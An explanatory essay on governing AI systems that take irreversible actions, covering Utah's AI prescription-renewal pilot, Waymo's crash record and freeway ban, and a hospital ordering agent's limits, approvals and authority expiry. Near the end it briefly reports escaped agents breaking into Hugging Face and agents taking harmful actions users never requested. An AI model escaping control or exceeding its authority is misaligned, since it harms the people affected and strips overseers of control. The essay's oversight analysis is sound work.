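In January 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the health company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient confirms her identity, and a chatbot asks about her prescriptions and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to a Doctronic doctor.

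The list of eligible drugs is the main constraint. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new one or change a treatment.

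In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, physicians were to check the AI's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. In May, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The early results therefore come from an AI that advises doctors, although most coverage calls the pilot autonomous.

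Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, physicians would disagree with six or seven proposed renewals in every 100 requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, about three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities.

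These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and automation bias could have raised how often they agreed. The state has started an independent review. The sample is also too small to reveal rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious injury, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none among the first 250.

### The dispute over medical records

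Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wants the pilot halted. One criticism is that the AI works from pharmacy records and the patient's answers, without the test results and doctors' notes in the patient's full medical record.

The state's AI office considered requiring access to that record and decided against it. It pointed out that pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill from their own records, and that busy clinics often approve renewals with little review. An estimated 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude the people with most to gain. The office also cited an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and ask why if they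 decline.

The office's own analysis weakens this case. The office acknowledges that recent test results matter most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient in person. It also argues that full records would add little because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes laboratory tests for several drugs still on the list.

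| Drug | Main concern | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for heart rhythm | Safety of heart-rhythm drugs in general | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, against blood clots | Bleeding | Ask about warning signs before every renewal and send any "yes" to a physician; require a visit at about 90 days and current test results |
| Prednisone, when taken long term | Blood sugar, bone loss and hormone problems | Require a physician visit at 60 days, then every three months |
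| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Disturbed salt levels | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days |

Accountability was also unsettled. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to the abstract of the JAMA Health Forum commentary. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had malpractice insurance covering the AI. But the company stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Liability insurance pays what the insured legally owes, so a patient would gain little from the policy if a court upheld those terms. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

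### Autonomous software and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic and treatment software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. Software that acts without a clinician cannot meet this condition, so its maker normally needs the FDA's authorisation for a particular use.

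The FDA has been more permissive towards Utah. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled no plan to intervene. Other developers cannot safely rely on this, because the FDA could change its position without having to withdraw an approval.

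Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In April 2018, the FDA authorised autonomous software called IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) to detect this damage in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No specialist has to read the images first.

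Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people in primary care clinics and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* (2018). The system detected 87.2% of cases that needed referral and cleared 90.7% of the other patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients needed referral, it would find about 87, miss about 13, and refer about 84 others unnecessarily.

The 13 missed patients could lose some of their sight, but the disease usually develops slowly enough for the next annual screening to detect many of these cases. The task is also narrow, and researchers can compare the software's answers with expert readers' answers. Doctronic's task is broader and its mistakes are harder to identify, yet it reached patients without a comparable trial.

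### Where a driverless car may drive

An operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions in which a driverless system may operate. It can specify a city, types of road, speeds and weather. In November 2026, Waymo offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but freeway trips in only five. A car that encounters conditions it cannot handle should stop somewhere safe.

When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, the company's remote assistants can suggest what to do, such as how to pass a lorry blocking the lane, but the software still drives the car. This works well when the car has already stopped. If an assistant took ten seconds to answer, a car moving at 65 miles per hour would travel about 950 feet in that time.

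California's rules of April 2026 require companies to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 miles for each stage for ordinary cars, or 100,000 miles in total. At the average human rate Waymo uses, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a person would have about a 69% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Meeting the minimum therefore cannot show that a car is safer than a human driver. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

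### How often Waymo's cars crash

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS). It does not require them to report miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash and covers every reporting company, but without mileage it cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

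Researchers also have to decide which crashes to count. Companies report even minor scrapes, while people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. The IIHS researchers examined each company report and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200.

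*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison on this scale. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported human crashes for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas. Waymo's later figures use the same basic method. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises separate research based on insurance claims.

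| Source | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections; significantly fewer injury crashes overall |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
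| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims; 90% fewer than for newer human-driven cars |

IIHS and Waymo closely agree on injury crashes, which is good evidence of a real reduction, although both rely on Waymo's reports and mileage. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. All these counts include crashes that another driver caused.

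Taxis drive at different times from private cars, which could distort the comparison. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that adjusting for this favours Waymo, because its cars drive more at night, when human crash rates are highest. After the adjustment, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

There is less evidence on the worst crashes. Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

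### The ban from California's freeways

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describe how the DMV reached that decision.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
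|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides after cars enter closed construction zones |
| June | It reports more than a dozen such incidents to NHTSA and recalls its cars, then resumes freeway service later in the year |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bans driverless freeway operation, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" |
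| 17 November | The ban becomes public; Waymo has also paused freeway rides in other states |

The construction incidents on Route 101 caused no collision or injury, so they would not appear in crash statistics. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the company's good record on city streets is weak evidence about this danger. The incidents also expose a weakness in operational design domains. A domain can include a freeway but exclude lanes closed for roadworks, and that limit works only if the car recognises the closure.

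Before the ban ends, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

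A recall of this kind usually means a software update, which can reach every car without a visit to a garage, but the update may not work. Waymo issued an update after its cars drove past stopped school buses with their stop signs out. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November into whether the update had fixed the problem. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had fully installed the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

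Regulators depend on companies to report such problems honestly. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's former rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

### From driver to company

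In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington (2026), a law firm. The notice carries no fine of its own. The DMV's power over permits matters more, because the DMV can limit where, when and how fast a whole fleet drives, or revoke the permit. Manufacturers must also prove that they can pay court judgments, which makes victims more likely to be paid.

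Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself to a company or other organisation, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. A person in the vehicle who could take over the driving is called the user-in-charge.

| Journey | Who answers for the driving | What remains with the person in the car |
|---|---|---|
| The car only assists the driver | The driver | All of a driver's duties |
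| The car drives itself with a user-in-charge | The authorised self-driving entity | Insurance, roadworthiness and taking over when the car asks |
| The car drives itself with nobody in charge | The authorised self-driving entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey | Nothing to do with the driving |

If a car in the second row runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution, but loses that immunity by ignoring a proper request to take over. The regulator can fine the company, restrict its authorisation or order it to put things right. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, and senior managers can be personally liable. If the car injures someone, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer under a separate 2018 law.

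The government aims to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". American crash studies do not directly show whether vehicles meet that standard, because the average human crash rate they use for comparison includes people who drive drunk or half asleep. Waymo acknowledges that it is hard to estimate a crash rate for sober drivers, since nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

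Medicine has no equivalent general transfer of responsibility. A doctor who approves an AI's recommendation is still the prescriber, much as a person using cruise control is still the driver. Responsibility can shift to the developer when no clinician makes the decision. The maker of LumineticsCore carries malpractice insurance for the software's diagnoses, and the American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its errors. But such systems are rare, and a developer's promise to accept liability is limited by its contract and insurance.

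### What makes up for irreversible harm

Each field relies on the conditions that are practical for it.

| Condition | Prescription renewals in Utah | Eye screening | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A list of about 190 drugs and a maximum supply of 90 days | One disease, in adults with no earlier diagnosis | Approved areas, roads and conditions |
| Monitoring | A physician reviews each renewal in the first phase | A specialist examines patients the software refers | Sensors and reports record crashes; remote staff help cars that are stuck |
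| Accountability | Doctronic's physicians and, if the state's changes take effect, the company | The clinic and the developer | The company that holds the permit |
| Evidence of safety | A few months of agreement with physicians | A trial with 900 patients | Hundreds of millions of miles |

When harm is irreversible, safety depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Constraints limit the harm, for example by keeping a car off fast roads or excluding dangerous drugs from those an agent may prescribe. Statistical evidence about the likelihood of errors can justify removing the human driver, even though crashes remain irreversible. Without that evidence, deployment would be an experiment on the public, and accountability would only determine who pays for the harm.

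The other conditions are still needed alongside statistics. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software, and an update could introduce a fault that doesn't show up in the average for months. Incident reports can reveal such a fault sooner, and regulators can use a permit condition to take the cars off the affected roads while the company repairs it.

Driving produces this evidence much faster than medicine. A crash is obvious within seconds and recorded by sensors, while the harm from a prescription renewal may look like ordinary illness. Utah could get better evidence by randomly assigning willing patients to AI renewals or to their usual clinic and comparing how many in each group later need hospital treatment. If 2% of patients normally need it within six months, the state would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%.

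## Deciding which actions to delegate, and on what terms

Utah did not hand the job of prescribing to an AI system. It picked out one action, renewing an existing prescription, and limited that action to about 190 drugs. Other organisations can divide up a job in the same way, because most jobs mix actions that are safe to delegate with others that are not. One procedure has six steps:

1. List the actions the agent could take, including those nobody wants it to take.
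2. Rate each action by the worst loss it could cause, its reversibility and its verification cost.
3. Set limits that software can enforce.
4. Decide whether someone checks the action before, during or after it.
5. Name an owner with the power to stop the agent.
6. State when the agent's authority expires.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Dayos, an automation firm based in Singapore, decided what to delegate to an agent for its staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. Another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security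 changes.

Scores like these are reliable only if people have thought of the worst case. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent gives an impostor access to someone's account, nobody can undo what the impostor reads before the password is reset again.

### A hospital's ordering agent

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to keep its storerooms supplied. The hospital lists the actions and rates them, with invented figures, as follows.

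| Action | Worst plausible loss | Can the hospital undo it? | What does checking it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels and catalogues | Very little | Nothing to undo | Seconds |
| Reorder gloves, syringes and similar supplies | $2,000 of surplus stock | Yes, until the supplier ships the order | Seconds, by comparing it with past orders |
| Replace an unavailable product with a similar one | An injury, if the product does not fit the equipment | Only until someone uses it | A nurse's or engineer's judgement |
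| Order an implant made for one patient | $20,000 and a delayed operation | No | The surgeon's specification |
| Cancel an order for an anaesthetic | Cancelled operations | Only if the supplier still has stock | A pharmacist's judgement |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every payment until someone notices | Rarely | A call to a number the hospital already has |

Rating each action separately shows dangers that a single rating for "ordering" would hide. Cancelling the anaesthetic order costs no money, so a spending cap wouldn't prevent it, yet it could do more harm than any surplus order.

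The hospital also needs limits that still work when the agent's information is wrong. IMDA warns that an invented stock figure could lead an agent to reorder far too much or too little. Suppose the hospital uses 100 boxes of gloves a week, and a faulty scanner reports that none are left. The agent orders 100 boxes every morning, and each order is below the $2,000 cap. An additional limit of 150 boxes in any seven days would stop it on the second morning. The faulty scanner would not affect this limit, which is based on the record of past orders.

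If the scanner instead reports 900 boxes when only 50 are left, the agent orders nothing and the storeroom runs out. Human approval can't catch this error because the agent proposes no order to review. The hospital therefore needs an alert when an item it buys every week has gone ten days without an order, and someone should occasionally count the boxes.

The ratings determine when each action is checked. A storeroom manager can review routine orders at 2 p.m., before the supplier ships them at 4 p.m. An order for a substitute product has to wait for approval, because a nurse may use the product soon after it arrives. IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, so the request for a substitute could show the two products side by side with the equipment they must fit.

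IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals. A low rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, so the hospital could also add a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue and set the purchasing system to block any that are approved.

The head of supplies owns the agent and can pause it without asking anyone, and a deputy can do the same at night. Clerks need to stay in practice at ordering by hand so that the wards still get supplies when the agent is paused. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when an approver cannot be reached. That is sensible for a $20,000 implant but could be dangerous for an urgent medicine, so the hospital also needs someone on call who can place the order.

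The agent's authority expires after 90 days unless the head of supplies renews it, and sooner if the model or its tools change. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company in IMDA's framework, sets a shorter period for the agent that runs its payroll. Its human resources director issues a new authorisation before each month's run, specifying which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer.

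The hospital's decisions fit in a short table.

| Decision | Actions | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Read stock levels and catalogues; reorder routine supplies | Approved suppliers only; $2,000 per order; no more than 150% of normal weekly use; review before shipping |
| Allowed with approval | Substitute a product; order an implant; cancel an order for medicine | A nurse or engineer, the surgeon, or a pharmacist approves each one |
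| Refused | Change bank details; add suppliers; order controlled drugs; change its own limits | Staff do these, and the hospital's systems reject any attempt by the agent |

### Official guidance

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026, according to a government statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

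The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. It also proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, to agents. The project would produce a non-binding practice guide. It would initially cover agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the hospital manage its own agent, but not handle contact from an unfamiliar supplier's sales agent.

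NIST received over 600 responses. A notice for a conference session on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still describes the work as a planned project. NIST has continued the discussion on its blog, where Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) discusses system design in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

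The EU AI Act creates legal duties, although most of those relevant here apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's credit or decides which emergency patients to treat first. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Companies that break a deployer's duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

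The hospital's ordering agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, since buying supplies is not a listed use. The hospital would have binding duties if it used a system to prioritise emergency patients.

| Point | IMDA: voluntary | Booth and colleagues: draft questions and plans | EU AI Act: binding for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Give the agent the least access it needs, and prefer limits enforced by software | How can a company set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are hard to predict? | Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use |
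| Monitoring | Require approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and audit the reviewers | How can agents keep records that nobody can alter? | Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Accountability | Divide responsibilities among teams and with suppliers | How can a company link an agent's action to a person's authorisation? | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
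| Ending authority | Limit permissions to a period or session, and review them after changes | How should companies revoke an agent's keys? | Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk |

The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can override or stop them and remain aware of automation bias. It leaves most decisions about individual actions to the provider and deployer. IMDA gives much more practical advice on those decisions, but its advice is voluntary.

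### Delegation contracts

An agent's terms will need to change as the hospital learns more about it. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Jonny Holmström, Umeå University, 2026) proposes a delegation contract for this, an internal record with no legal force. The contract covers one workflow and sets out which actions the agent may take, what evidence it needs, when it must stop and ask, who can suspend it, and when someone must renew its authority.

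The contract also assigns the agent to one of three tiers. At tier 1, the agent advises and a person acts. At tier 2, the agent carries out narrowly defined actions if it passes specified checks. At tier 3, the agent completes a defined class of routine actions without approval, but within limits, and the actions are logged. Each move to a higher tier needs a new authorisation.

Holmström bases this on the "jagged frontier", the observation that AI can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on some tasks but gave fewer correct answers on another. So the hospital agent's good record with gloves is weak evidence that it can choose a substitute catheter.

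Holmström thinks the most dangerous case is a capable agent whose authority nobody has written down. Because the agent is useful, people are tempted to extend its role, sometimes without noticing. If the hospital's software puts a one-click "order" button beside each of the agent's suggestions, clerks may start clicking without checking, and the agent is then effectively placing the orders.

Holmström's contract template requires up to four people to sign for tiers 2 and 3, which is a lot of work for a task as minor as ordering paper towels. Holmström exempts casual uses in which the agent receives no authority, and adds that high-stakes uses need further testing and controls. He illustrates the contract with a billing department but does not test whether companies that use one make fewer mistakes.

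### How many clean runs are enough

Before the hospital lets the agent place routine orders without approval, it can have a clerk review the agent's proposals and count the mistakes. Suppose each order has the same independent chance p of a serious mistake. The chance of seeing none in n orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

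(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 orders without a mistake, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The acceptable failure rate depends on what a mistake costs. If the agent saves $10 of staff time per routine order and a mistake costs $2,000, it breaks even at a failure rate of 0.5%. To be confident that the rate is below this, the hospital needs 600 orders without a mistake, which takes 12 weeks at 50 orders a week. If the agent also saves $10 per implant order but a mistake costs $20,000, the rate must be below 0.05%, so the hospital needs 6,000 orders without a mistake. At two implant orders a week, that would take about 58 years. Staff should therefore keep approving implant orders unless the hospital can get evidence from elsewhere, such as other hospitals that use the same agent.

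The count also assumes that the clerk notices every mistake. If clerks miss half of them, a clean record of n orders shows only that the failure rate is below about 6/n.

Restarting the count after each mistake can make a poor agent look good. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of completing its first 300 orders without a mistake. But if the hospital keeps restarting the count, that agent will eventually complete 300 in a row without a mistake, after about 1,900 orders on average. The hospital should instead count every mistake since the agent last changed. With one mistake in n orders, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital needs about 470 orders in total to bring the bound back below 1%.

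Orders are also not fully independent. Six hundred orders in a quiet summer provide little evidence of how the agent will cope with a winter shortage, and a new model may make mistakes that the old one did not.

Organisations can handle this uncertainty by widening an agent's authority in stages. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to external tools. IMDA reports that GovTech is beginning to extend them to developers in other government agencies, and then to contractors. Early problems, such as too many approval requests, led GovTech to change the controls before more people depended on them.

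### Taking authority back

The hospital should decide in advance when to reduce the agent's authority, because people who have come to rely on an agent may be tempted to excuse its failures. Holmström's triggers for a review include an incident, a new model, a change of data source and a shift in how often staff override the agent. The hospital might start requiring approval for routine orders again after three surplus deliveries in a month, and suspend the agent at once if it tries to change a supplier's bank details.

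Taking authority away from an agent should be easier than granting it. In Holmström's billing example, several people had to sign before the agent could act, but either the workflow's owner or a risk reviewer can suspend it.

The hospital should find out what went wrong before it restores the agent's authority. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends verifying and strengthening an agent's containment before it resumes work. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to deployers. If the ordering agent got past the $2,000 cap, the hospital would repair the cap and test it by trying to exceed it before restarting the agent. If the hospital fixed only the agent, another mistake could get past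 the cap in the same way.

### Should anyone have to approve every action?

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action. It argues that such rules add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its later data on Claude Code give this some support. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Plans may give users more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that people can review critically when a decision seems worth their time. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off, so if the law required them to approve every action, many might do so without much review.

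Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences between users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

Anthropic sells agents, and nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where tests catch many mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that people may keep approving actions for longer in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A regulator can also inspect a record of approvals more easily than it can establish that someone was able to intervene. And it is too late to intervene after an irreversible action. These are good reasons to require approval for a short list of actions, which is compatible with Anthropic's objection to requiring it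 for all of them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, because a model's errors compound over many steps and a system free to run any code could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

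One answer is that autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, since an agent in a sealed sandbox can do little harm however freely it runs code. The proposal is also hard to turn into a rule, because Mitchell and colleagues' scale doesn't match their definition. The scale puts any model that creates and runs new code at the highest level, which would include ordinary coding agents, but the definition covers only agents that go beyond their constraints. Their worry about losing control is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's escaped agents later broke into Hugging Face, where the four researchers worked.

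Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would apply to the company's own models. It ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. The argument for this ranking is that people can usually finish an incomplete task themselves, but they may not discover that an agent has bypassed a control until after this has caused damage.

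However, stopping is not always safe. If the hospital's agent stops ordering a medicine because its authority expired overnight, patients could suffer even though the agent followed the rules. That risk justifies having the agent alert someone and keeping a clerk who can place the order, but it does not justify letting the agent extend its own authority. It is too early to tell how well models will follow the code, because Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

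The hospital's terms are compatible with all three positions. Routine orders go through without approval, the agent cannot change its own limits, and the head of supplies can stop it at any time. The positions conflict more when legislators have to write one rule for many kinds of agent. If the rule named the particular actions that need approval, legislators would not have to require approval for everything or define full autonomy. The EU AI Act already has a rule like this. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.
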